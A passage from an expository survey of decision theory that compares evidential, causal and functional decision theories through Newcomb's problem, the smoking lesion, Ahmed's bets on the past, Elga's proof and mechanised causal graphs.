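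Eells and Elliott Sober replied that standards of rational choice apply less fully when slips are linked to the outcome in this way. Armendt thinks this defense of EDT would work only if the agent would perform the same act whatever she decided. If slips are rare, she still has a real decision to make, and he thinks EDT gives her the wrong advice. A defender of EDT could evaluate the *choice* to cooperate instead of the act, since her motives do screen off the choice. That would correct the recommendation in this example, but not for an agent who doesn't know her motives.

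### Conditional causal decision theory

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that CDT recommends the wrong act in some problems where an act is evidence about its own outcome. In one of them, an assassin is deciding whether to pull the trigger, and knows that pulling it would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10 to him, a miss −100, and holding fire 0. He is almost sure he won't shoot, so he thinks there is a 5% chance he has the lesion, but he would raise that to 90% if he learned that he was shooting.

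- Shooting, by his present credences: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- Shooting, by the credences he would have on shooting: 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 100 = −89

CDT implies that he should shoot, given his present credences. Egan considers this plainly wrong and blames CDT for ignoring the evidence that the act provides.

Dorothy Edgington responded in 2011 with a theory that judges each option by the credences the agent would have on choosing it. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, gives its formula as:

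Value of A = Σ P(A causally influences O | A) × u(O), summing over the possible outcomes O.

Edgington wanted a theory that would handle Egan's cases and still recommend smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Mohajeri argues that hers does not. In his example, a smoker has a 60% chance of cancer and a non-smoker 20%. A long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. Smoking causes the pleasure, which is part of both "short life with smoking" and "long life with smoking", so he counts it as influencing whichever of these outcomes occurs. Quitting similarly influences both of its outcomes. The formula then gives:

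- Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5
- Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Edgington gave smoking a value of 11 and quitting a value of 0, because she asked only whether smoking would cause the short life and whether quitting would cause the long one. Mohajeri objects that the result depends on which part of an outcome we ask about. If we ask whether smoking would cause the *long* life, the same method gives smoking a value of 1. Edgington told him by email that her calculation was not a proper way of averaging, and that she hoped there was a proper way consistent with the rest of her paper.

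His general argument compares the formula's weights with EDT's. If A causes O and A happens, then O happens, so the weight on O can never be greater than P(O | A). The two are equal if every outcome includes something that the act causes. If the act has some effect, we can always describe outcomes in enough detail to meet this condition. The argument for equality assumes that influencing part of an outcome counts as influencing the whole, which is doubtful. If someone paints her front door red before a flood, it isn't obvious that she has influenced the outcome "red door and flooded house".

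A second argument avoids that assumption. EDT's weights add up to 1. If any of Edgington's weights is smaller than EDT's, hers add up to less than 1 and the result is not an average, the same fault Schwarz found in Sobel's restricted formula. So Edgington's theory either agrees with EDT or fails to give a proper expected value.

We can get the same result more directly from Lewis's formula. If we replace the probability of each dependency hypothesis, P(K), with its probability given the act, P(K | A), the formula becomes Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K), which equals V(A), the value that EDT assigns.

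A causal decision theorist can still use the evidence an act would provide if she applies it to every option she compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an option *self-ratifying* if it has the greatest expected utility given that the agent takes it. Two-boxing is self-ratifying, because an agent who learned that she was taking both boxes would still value two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing. Neither of the assassin's options is self-ratifying. If he learned that he was shooting, holding fire would have the higher expected utility by 89, and if he learned that he was holding fire, shooting would have the higher expected utility by 4.5.

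Gallow and David Barnett propose choosing the option that does best by this measure, even if it fails the test. On these figures, the assassin should hold fire, and the agent facing Newcomb's boxes should still take both. In the version of Death in Damascus with a $1 journey, the man should stay, because leaving would look better by $999 if he stayed, while staying would look better by $1,001 if he left. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take, even though that option has better prospects than any alternative given the information that taking it provides.

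## Determinism, and whether to hold the past or the laws fixed

The contradiction that the 2013 critic found in CDT arises only if an agent holds both the past and the deterministic laws fixed while supposing that she acts differently. The harder problem is that if she lets either one differ, CDT recommends bets that look foolish.

### Two consistent suppositions

Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the puzzle as a conflict between four plausible claims. In a deterministic world, if an agent had chosen differently:

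- no law of nature would have been broken;
- the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same;
- something would have been different from how it actually is;
- anything that follows from what would have been the case would also have been the case.

Under determinism, the laws and the initial conditions together imply everything that happens, including an agent's choice. Standard theories of counterfactuals accept that something would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, so they have to say that the laws or the initial conditions would have been different. If a theory denied that anything would have been different, all of the agent's options would have the same expected utility.

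Lewis rejected the claim about the laws. *Causal Decision Theory is false* explains his view with the example of Nixon, who does not press the button on his washing machine. To find out what would have happened if he had pressed it, we consider a world that is exactly like ours until just before the choice. Then a neuron fires that did not fire in our world. Lewis called such an event a *small miracle*. Nixon presses the button, everything afterwards follows our laws, and an hour later his clothes are ready.

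This story contains no contradiction. On Lewis's account, laws are true regularities that belong to the system with the best combination of simplicity and informativeness, so a regularity cannot be a law of a world where it has an exception. The miracle breaks our laws, but not those of the imagined world. This also answers the complaint that Chell, the robot, imagined a world that violates its own laws.

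Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws fixed and lets the past differ, all the way back to the initial conditions. The differences can be as small as a slightly different arrangement of atoms. The resulting history obeys our laws from beginning to end, so it is also consistent. Like the critic's proposal, Dorr's starts from a different earlier state, but it need not lead to one-boxing, because the difference may be too small for a fallible predictor to notice.

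Both views have odd consequences. On Lewis's view, if you had chosen not to read a paper, our best theory of physics would have been false. On Dorr's, the universe would have begun differently. Gallow finds both consequences hard to believe, because a choice does not seem to influence the laws or the beginning of the universe. A theory of counterfactuals might be acceptable despite such oddness, but a decision theory that uses counterfactuals must also give good advice.

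### A bet on the past

In the best-known test, from Arif Ahmed, Billie offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true.

| | P is true | P is false |
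|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Under Lewis's supposition, the distant past would have been the same whichever bet she took. Let p be her probability for P. Then:

- U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT recommends Bet 1 because it is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever p is. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses, and she also knows that a bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she followed CDT's advice.

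*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes Bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature. Among the possibilities that CDT considers, Suzie wins the $10 only if the past and the laws determined that she would lower her hand and she raises it anyway. That would take a miracle, and she is certain that none will occur.

The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Suppose it costs $10 to play, the clear box holds $9, and the opaque box holds $11 if the past leads to one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Taking one box then yields $1 or −$10, as Bet 2 does, and taking both yields $10 or −$1, as Bet 1 does. Ahmed considers the objection that we therefore learn nothing new from the bet. He replies that many reflective people take both boxes even when the predictor cannot be wrong, but that everyone he had asked, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision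 theorists among them denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. Ahmed adds that believing in determinism is not eccentric, unlike believing in a supernatural predictor.

This informal survey shows that the bet is more persuasive than the boxes, but it doesn't show that the two cases call for different answers. A two-boxer who accepts the perfect predictor could take Bet 1, lose her dollar, and say that Bet 2 would have cost her ten. Anyone who finds that response absurd has a reason to reconsider taking both boxes.

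Denying determinism does not remove the problem. Suppose a proposition Q about the past is true of 20% of the people who take Bet 1 and 80% of those who take Bet 2. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT prefers Bet 1 by $2, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

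Dorr's supposition does better here. If Suzie raised her hand, the past would have been one that led her to raise it, so she would lose $1. If she lowered it, she would win $1. CDT then recommends Bet 2. Taken alone, this test would favour holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary.

### Bets on the laws and on history

Ahmed's companion case is a more direct problem for small miracles. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) gives a version in which a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. She has strong evidence that it does. She must end the paper by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about writing the truth. Writing a truth is worth 1 to her, and writing a falsehood is worth 0.

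Suppose she is 99% confident of L and thinks she is equally likely to endorse or deny it, whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever she wrote. With small miracles, her options look like this.

| What is actually the case | Probability | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.495 | True | True, since a miracle would make L false |
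| L is true and she denies it | 0.495 | False, since a miracle would make L false | False |
| L is false | 0.01 | False | True |

Endorsing L is worth 0.495 and denying it is worth 0.505, so CDT recommends denying a theory that she is almost sure is true. This result holds whatever she expects to write. If she thinks she will endorse L with probability e, endorsing it is worth 0.99e and denying it is worth 0.99e + 0.01, so denying L is always worth 0.01 more.

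If she keeps the laws fixed, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01, as one would expect. But Williamson and Sandgren point out that the same difficulty then arises for bets about the past. Suppose the scientist's paper is instead about H, the hypothesis that the universe was once in a certain exact state, and she is almost sure of both H and determinism. On Dorr's view, if she endorses H and H is true, H would have been false had she denied it, so her denial would have been correct. CDT therefore permits her to deny H, for the same reason that it permitted her to deny L when small miracles were allowed.

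Dorr can answer that people care more about the laws than about the exact arrangement of atoms at some past time, so it matters less if that arrangement varies. This is plausible as an account of ordinary speech, but it doesn't help someone who has bet on H.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes another bet that defeats this view, with the same payoffs as Suzie's. The proposition is now that the state the *actual* world was in at noon yesterday, combined with whatever laws hold, determines that she does not raise her arm. If we hold the laws fixed when we suppose a different act, the proposition's truth value stays fixed too, because the word "actual" ties it to yesterday's real state. So CDT recommends raising her arm, which it values at $9 more than not raising it, and she is again certain to lose.

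The table shows the advice that each supposition produces.

| Bet | Past fixed, with a small miracle | Laws fixed, with a different past |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie's bet on the past | Take Bet 1 and lose | Take Bet 2 and win |
| Endorsing or denying L | Deny L at 99% confidence | Endorse L |
| Endorsing or denying H | Endorse H | Denying H is permitted at 99% confidence |

### Elga's proof

Adam Elga proved that the conflict does not depend on the details of Lewis's view or Dorr's. His *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) pairs two problems, which Fusco describes and replies to. In both, the agent either raises her hand or does not. D is a deterministic theory of physics that she is very confident in. H is the fullest description of initial conditions that, according to D, lead to her raising her hand.

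In Problem 1, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she doesn't raise it and D is false. She should presumably raise it. Problem 2 is a Newcomb problem. If she raises her hand, she gets a million dollars if H is true and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't raise it, she gets a thousand dollars more in either case. A causal decision theorist will say she should not raise it.

Elga's table shows how likely each combination is when she supposes each act.

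| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she does not | 0 | d | e | f |

Two entries are zero because a supposition must be consistent. If D and H are both true, she raises her hand, and if D is true and H is false, she doesn't. The other entries are all positive.

1. Raising her hand is better in Problem 1 only if a > d + f.
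2. Not raising it is better in Problem 2 only if (a + b) × $1,000,000 is less than d × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A committed two-boxer will want this to hold however small the thousand is in comparison with the million, so a + b can be no greater than d.
3. Since a is greater than d + f but no greater than d − b, it follows that f + b is less than zero. No two positive numbers add up to less than zero.

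When the agent supposes that she does not raise her hand, either D or H must become less likely. If D becomes less likely, she may bet against her best theory in Problem 1. If H does, the past varies with her act, and she takes the million-dollar gamble in Problem 2.

The proof strictly covers only theories that recommend two-boxing at all stakes. With the usual prizes of a million and a thousand, both verdicts are possible if b + f is below 0.001. But a theory that gave good advice only at certain stakes would not satisfy many causal decision theorists.

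One might let the bet determine what to hold fixed, since counterfactuals change with context. In Gallow's example, someone at the top of a tall building can truly say "if you jumped, you would die", and her friend can truly reply "if I jumped, there would be a safety net". An agent could similarly hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. The proof would not apply, because the numbers in the table would differ between the two problems. This policy also handles the scientist's choices about L and H. But it fails for Suzie, because her bet is on the past and holding the past fixed leads her to Bet 1. It also gives no clear guidance about a single bet on both the past and the laws.

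Fusco argues that the numbers can differ for another reason. Using Skyrms's model of deliberation, she denies that the agent must evaluate both problems with the same initial credences. She treats the laws as a predictor of the agent's acts. An agent who leans towards raising her hand becomes more confident that the past led to it, and one who leans the other way becomes more confident that it did not. So the agent may be nearly sure of H by the end of Problem 1 and nearly sure that H is false by the end of Problem 2.

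This weakens the proof, since the inequalities come from different problems, but it leaves open how she should evaluate the act she is about to reject. Fusco's condition on imaging requires a state to keep its probability if the agent is certain that her acts do not affect it. Suppose that at the end of Problem 1 she gives D and H a probability of 99% each. If supposing that she keeps her hand down changed neither probability, the probability that D and H are both true would be at least 98%, although together they imply that she raises her hand. She must therefore lower one of the probabilities or allow an impossible combination. A change of credences does not save the appeal to small miracles in the scientist's case either, because denying L was better by 0.01 whatever she expected to write.

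### Keeping both the past and the laws

Another response is to accept the impossible combinations. Williamson and Sandgren follow Daniel Nolan in proposing to add *impossible worlds*, which are descriptions of how things could not be, to Lewis's theory. When the scientist supposes an act that our past and laws rule out, she considers a world with that past and those laws in which she does it anyway. If L is true, it stays true whatever she writes, so endorsing it is worth 0.99 to her and denying it is worth 0.01. The same reasoning gives the right answer about H.

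The critic of 2013 was right that the agent in this version of CDT supposes something contradictory. But this does not undermine her reasoning, because she does not have to accept further contradictions as a result. On Nolan's theory, a world is less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. A world in which Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than one in which every statement is true. The agent allows one impossibility, at the point where her act departs from what the laws require, and otherwise reasons as usual. She does not go on to prove that two different states are the same, as the critic feared she would.

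Someone who dislikes impossible worlds can read the bet differently. Williamson and Sandgren suggest that scientists who endorse L mean that it holds in the actual world. If she had denied L, a small miracle would have occurred in the imagined world, but L would still have been true of the actual world, so her denial would have been mistaken. This reading avoids the contradiction and gives the same figures. But a bet on L without the reference to the actual world needs separate treatment. On the view that admits only possible worlds, they deny that such a bet is a coherent decision.

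Elga's proof does not apply to the version with impossible worlds, because the zeros in his table become positive numbers. An agent can then raise her hand in Problem 1 and leave it down in Problem 2. But this version does not help Suzie. If neither the past nor the laws would have been different, P would have had the same truth value whichever bet she took, so CDT still recommends Bet 1. Williamson and Sandgren recognize this and treat her case as a separate problem.

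Gallow also holds the past and the laws fixed, but he doesn't assert that both would have been the same together. He uses two bets with the same payoffs to show why we should want to hold each fixed. The agent is certain that nothing ever breaks the laws and that the initial conditions were c. The "expected" column below covers the case where there is no miracle in one bet, and the case where the initial conditions were c in the other.

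| | As the agent expects | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A looks obviously right in both cases. But if counterfactuals allow small miracles, CDT recommends Bet B in the bet on miracles, because B would have paid $1 more whichever bet the agent takes. If she takes A and wins $10, she would have won $11 with B. If she takes B and wins $1, she would have won nothing with A. Dorr's view leads to the same mistake in the bet on initial conditions.

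On Gallow's theory, a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. A model uses variables to represent matters such as which bet the agent takes and whether a miracle occurs. To suppose a different bet, we change the bet variable and hold fixed everything it does not influence. In a model with variables for the bet and the miracle, the bet does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so there would still have been no miracle. In another model, which has the initial conditions in place of the miracle, the bet does not influence those conditions, so they would have been the same too. CDT then recommends Bet A both times.

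No correct model can contain all three variables, because Gallow requires that the variables in a model be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. If there is no miracle and the initial conditions are c, the agent cannot choose differently. His theory therefore implies that if the agent had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but not that both would have been true together. He gives up the last of his four claims, that whatever follows from what would have been the case would also have been the case.

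Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a blog post to which Gallow replied in January 2023. Several concern the claim that a choice has no influence on miracles. If the nearest world in which the agent chooses differently always contains a miracle, whether there is a miracle seems to depend on her choice. Gallow answers that to establish influence we must also consider slightly different ways she could have made her actual choice, and on Lewis's view those involve miracles too. So whether a miracle occurs does not vary with her choice in the regular way that influence requires. Schwarz objects that this is not similarity in the ordinary sense, since no world is more similar to ours than ours is to itself, and he sees little independent reason for the change.

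In another of his examples, a model that only partly describes the laws seems to imply that if the agent had bet that a past atrocity never happened, the atrocity would not have happened. Gallow conceded that the simplified theory in his paper allows this, and that he needs a stricter requirement from his earlier work, under which a model must pass the same tests in the imagined worlds as in the actual one. Schwarz found this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle in it may well have a different causal structure.

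His most telling objection for decision theory concerns combined bets. Gallow's theory recommends betting that there is no miracle, and it also recommends betting that the initial conditions are c. Suppose a single deal pays $1 for each of these propositions that is true. Gallow thinks it is unclear what the agent should do when a bet depends on both the past and the laws, because no correct model covers the case. Yet this deal seems to be just the two smaller bets combined.

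Gallow replied with an example in which an agent can accept a bet only by flipping a coin. A bet that the coin will not land heads may be worth taking, and so may a bet that it will not land tails, but a bet that it will land neither heads nor tails is certain to lose. The example shows that an agent can lack control over each of two propositions and still control whether both are true, since she can choose not to flip the coin. It does not quite answer Schwarz, because the losing bet pays only if *both* propositions are true, whereas his deal pays separately for each. If the coin bets were combined in that way, flipping the coin would always pay exactly one prize, as the separate bets would lead us to expect.

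Gallow's theory also seems to get Suzie's original bet wrong. P concerns the state of the world on a day long ago, judged by the actual laws. Her choice does not influence that state, and P is compatible with either choice if miracles are possible. A correct model can therefore contain both P and her choice, and it implies that P would have had the same truth value if she had chosen differently. CDT then recommends Bet 1 again.

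### Setting aside outcomes that would break the laws

The remaining replies concern the table of payoffs. Suzie cannot win $10 or lose $10 unless the laws fail, so perhaps she has no reason to consider those amounts. Howard Sobel and James Joyce went further and denied that such cases are decisions. Sobel argued that an agent in this position cannot consistently think that more than one act is open to her. Joyce, more carefully, accepted that people can make decisions under determinism, but argued that when each state in the table implies a single act, the agent is only finding out what she will do. On his view, she could not have done better because she could not have done otherwise.

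In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) answer that Suzie doesn't know what she is determined to do, so she can deliberate as people do in any other deterministic situation. It would be strange if she lost her power to decide merely because someone offered her a bet about the past. They also describe a case in which each state rules out one of three acts but leaves the other two open.

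| | State P (rules out A) | State Q (rules out B) | State R (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the states are equally likely, CDT gives A an expected value of about 33 and each of the other acts about 7. But A can pay 100 only in the state that prevents her from choosing it, so A is plainly the wrong choice. The choice is genuine even by Joyce's standard, because two acts remain open in every state.

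In their own theory, *Selective Causal Decision Theory*, the agent excludes the combinations of act and state that she knows would break the laws. For each act, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to one and calculates expected utility in the usual way. In the case above, A is worth 0 and the other options are worth 10 each. Suzie's Bet 1 is worth −$1 and her Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2.

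Sandgren and Williamson maintain that the theory is still causal. The agent ignores the $10 prize because trying to win it is futile, not because her act would be evidence that she had lost. This reason differs from EDT's, but the two theories give the same figures when every state settles which act she does. The only states that remain for an act are then those in which she does it, so the rescaled probabilities are the same as the probabilities given the act.

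Selective CDT combines well with the authors' later proposal about laws. The scientist who does not know what L implies about her own behaviour has no combination to cross out, so she endorses L. If a physicist tells her that L determines that she will not endorse it, she can no longer endorse it truthfully without breaking the laws, and the combined theory recommends denying it. Selective CDT also handles a bet that pays $100 if the agent does not actually take it and costs $10 if she does, while declining costs nothing. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that she will take the bet, CDT assigns it an expected utility of 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $10 = $94.50, provided that what she *actually* does stays fixed when she supposes otherwise. Selective CDT values the bet at −$10.

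This approach is weakest when Suzie is slightly less than certain. Suppose she is only 99% sure that each possible past determines her choice in the way described. Sandgren and Williamson consider three rules for when she may exclude an outcome: when she is certain that it would break the laws, when she is confident enough that it would, or when she knows that it would. They do not choose between these rules. Under the certainty rule, she should take Bet 2 if she is certain and switch to Bet 1 if she has the slightest doubt. But if P matches her act 99% of the time, people who take Bet 1 lose an average of 89 cents and people who take Bet 2 gain the same amount. A confidence threshold only moves the sudden switch to a different level of confidence.

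The same question affects Elga's Problem 2. If the agent is certain of D, she has to cross out the cases where H is true and she keeps her hand down, and where H is false and she raises it. Raising her hand is then worth a million dollars and keeping it down is worth a thousand, so Selective CDT recommends the one-boxer's choice. If she has even the slightest doubt about D, the strict rule restores all four outcomes and recommends the two-boxer's choice.

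### Kment on whether the facts determine the act

Kment makes the transition gradual. He thinks it was a mistake in earlier versions of CDT to evaluate an act by how likely it is to cause a good outcome. On his view, the agent should instead ask how likely a good outcome is in the worlds where she does the act and everything her decision does not affect is as it actually is. She should also assume that the act is compatible with those unaffected facts. Suzie's raising her hand is compatible with them only if the past did not determine that she would lower it. On that assumption P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Bet 2 is worth $1 by the same reasoning.

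Kment shows that this amounts to a mixture of the two rival theories:

Value of A = w × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A).

The weight w reflects how likely the agent thinks it is that the unaffected facts determine her act. EDT's value is calculated on the assumption that they do, and CDT's on the assumption that they do not, so an agent who is certain of one assumption should follow the corresponding theory. This handles both Kment's own bet and Suzie's, since the agent in each is certain of determinism. She does not have to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different, because she never considers a world in which either is different.

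A drawback is that she will often take one box. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 under CDT. If the predictor is equally accurate whether or not the facts determine her act, and w is the same for both options, one-boxing has the higher value once w is above 1/980. The assumption that the act is compatible with the facts lowers w somewhat. Even so, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both will take one box if she thinks the probability that the facts determine her act is above about 0.2%.

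Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT in some Newcomb problems. He rejects the general principle that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state she cannot affect, and defends a restricted version. A two-boxer will probably think the restricted version is too weak, but she then needs another reason to refuse Bet 1, which is also better in every state that Suzie cannot affect.

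## Placing the intervention on the decision procedure instead of the act

An agent who reasons with a causal graph can choose which variable to intervene on. CDT intervenes on the act. Several other theories use the same kind of calculation but intervene upstream, on whatever produces the act, as incogn suggested in the 2013 thread. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes two ways to do this. The agent can set her "innards", a physical state that produces her choice and can be examined by a predictor who scans her brain. Or she can set the output of an abstract mathematical computation that she and the predictor both carry out.

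### Setting the disposition

In the disposition model of Newcomb's problem (A ← T → B), the act A always matches the disposition T, and the prediction matches it 99% of the time. A follower of CDT deletes the factor for the act, P(A | T). An agent who intervenes on her disposition deletes P(T) instead and keeps the other factors, so her choice of disposition determines both her act and the chance that the box is full:

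- do(T = one box): 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- do(T = both boxes): 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These figures match EDT's because nothing in the graph causes T. The intervention therefore has no arrows to remove, and setting T changes the other probabilities exactly as learning T would. Since the act A always matches the disposition T, learning A amounts to learning T.

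In the smoking lesion case, the disposition does have a cause:

cancer ← lesion → disposition → smoking

Suppose, as before, that 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers have the lesion. Suppose also that half of all people smoke, so that half have the lesion. Setting the disposition removes the arrow from the lesion to the disposition, so the agent's chance of having the lesion stays at 50% whichever disposition she considers.

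| Method | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act (EDT) | $403,000 | $598,000 |
| Intervening on the disposition | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Intervening on the act (CDT) | $501,000 | $500,000 |

An agent who intervenes on her disposition therefore takes one box and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this combination does best, and they report that Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently choose it.

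The combination depends on how far upstream the intervention goes. If determinism is true and the agent places the intervention at the beginning of the universe, no causal arrows remain for her to cut, and she is in effect comparing consistent histories, as the critic of 2013 wanted. That would bring back EDT's advice about smoking. So a theory of this kind needs a reason to stop at the disposition. The obvious reason is that her disposition, unlike the lesion, is part of how she decides.

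### Spohn's early decisions

Some philosophers think that CDT itself leads to one-boxing once the graph includes the right variable. Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to find the usual excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he adds a variable to the graph for the agent's *decision situation*, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her act.

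He develops the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you make your decision at noon, the scan is already over and you have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. If you make it before midnight, the graph is different:

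scan ← decision → drinking

The decision now causes both the reward and the illness. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness to you, you should decide to drink. For Spohn, you have decided only if you also refuse to reconsider, so at noon you drink.

He proposes the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with the prediction in place of the scan. If your decision situation influences the prediction, you should decide to take one box. Ellery Eells had used a different graph, in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision situation. His tickle defence recommends taking both boxes on that graph.

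Spohn also explains that if we leave the decision situation out of the graph, the act and the prediction still depend on each other probabilistically, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. This arrow runs from the act to the earlier prediction. It cannot point to the act, because Spohn agrees with Levi that a deliberating agent has no relevant probabilities for her own acts. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it looks like backward causation but only reflects a common cause that the smaller graph omits.

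This doesn't commit Spohn to counting every correlation. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says that someone with the desire should smoke. But if the *desire* causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he says that a rational person should not have the desire and so should not smoke. Suppose that 99% of people with the desire get cancer and 1% of the rest do. With the usual payoffs, setting the desire to "yes" is worth $11,000 and setting it to "no" $990,000, the same values as for taking two boxes and taking one. An agent who intervenes only on the act would smoke, since by then abstaining no longer protects her.

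Spohn recognizes that timing makes this difficult to apply to Newcomb's problem, because the agent seems to decide only when she stands in front of the boxes, after the prediction. He suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and that deliberating reveals this to her, much as people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be a weak part of his account.

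It is a serious weakness if the aim is to persuade two-boxers, many of whom already accept that an early commitment to one-boxing would be worthwhile. An agent who can still reconsider in front of the boxes will get $1,000 more by taking both, and one who can't has no decision left to make there. Spohn's argument is more convincing for the toxin puzzle, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

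### The output of a function

In Spohn's graph, the common cause is one person's mental state. FDT replaces that state with the output of a mathematical function. An agent who follows FDT proceeds roughly as follows.

1. She regards her decision procedure as a function, f, which takes her beliefs and goals, x, and returns an act.
2. She works out what else depends on f(x), such as a copy of her or a predictor's model of her.
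3. She supposes that f(x) is "take one box", and makes the same change everywhere that f(x) appears.
4. She works out what would follow, calculates the expected utility, and repeats the exercise for "take both boxes".
5. She chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in the second step *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. In their example, someone who sees a calculator give 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 can be fairly sure that another calculator on the opposite side of the globe will give the same answer. A malfunction is always possible, which weakens the dependence without removing it.

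If the predictor's model of f is right 99% of the time, intervening on the decision procedure gives the same values as setting the disposition, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion case, the agent's chance of cancer is the same whichever output f gives, because neither the lesion nor the cancer represents f, so she smokes.

### Three theories in one diagram

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable in a graph a second variable as a parent. This *mechanism* variable specifies how the ordinary variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is a *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent would do on each observation she might make. Their graph for Newcomb's problem is:

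decision ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction

The graph does not need a separate variable for the agent's character, because her decision rule explains why the prediction matches her choice. Let D be the decision, R the decision rule and U the utility, and let E stand for an expected value. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the theories as follows:

- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), what the agent observes]
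- EDT: E[U | D = d, what the agent observes]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

FDT's formula leaves out what the agent observes, which is called *updatelessness*. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts the million in the second box only if he expects the agent to leave the thousand behind after seeing the million. Followers of CDT and EDT can see whether the million is there, so they take both boxes. A follower of FDT asks which rule would have had the best results, and takes only the second box because a rule of doing so makes it likely that the million is there.

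The graph for two copies of a program depends on what we mean by intervening on a decision rule. We could change what one machine produces when it compiles the source code, leaving the other copy alone. Or we could suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both copies. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of causality physical and the second logical. The table shows the resulting choices.

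| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on the act (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Conditions on the act (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Intervenes on the rule, physical causality | One box | One box | Defects |
| Intervenes on the rule, logical causality (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperates |

MacDermott and colleagues propose treating FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a rule instead of an act and uses logical causality. The third row of the table shows the first change alone, which is enough for one-boxing but not for cooperation with a copy. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, S. A. Barnett proposes a "policy-based causal decision theory" for artificial agents, which also replaces acts with policies.

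### Whether FDT is a causal decision theory

The Alignment Forum's page *Causal Decision Theory* goes further, describing FDT as "explicitly a causal decision theory" that intervenes as CDT does, but at a different point, and then traces the consequences. The page names no author. One of its examples involves Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released in February 2026, so at least some of the text is recent. The page is openly partisan and accuses academic defenders of CDT of refusing to hear the case against them.

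The page uses "causal" in a broad sense, for a theory that relies on counterfactual conditionals. It compares three sentences about Kennedy's assassin. The first two are the evidential and causal conditionals about Oswald discussed earlier. The third is about what would happen if Oswald's algorithm output "do not shoot" everywhere it runs. Since nobody else in the story acts on a prediction of Oswald, the second and third sentences both imply that Kennedy would have lived longer. These two kinds of conditional have different implications when something other than the agent runs the algorithm.

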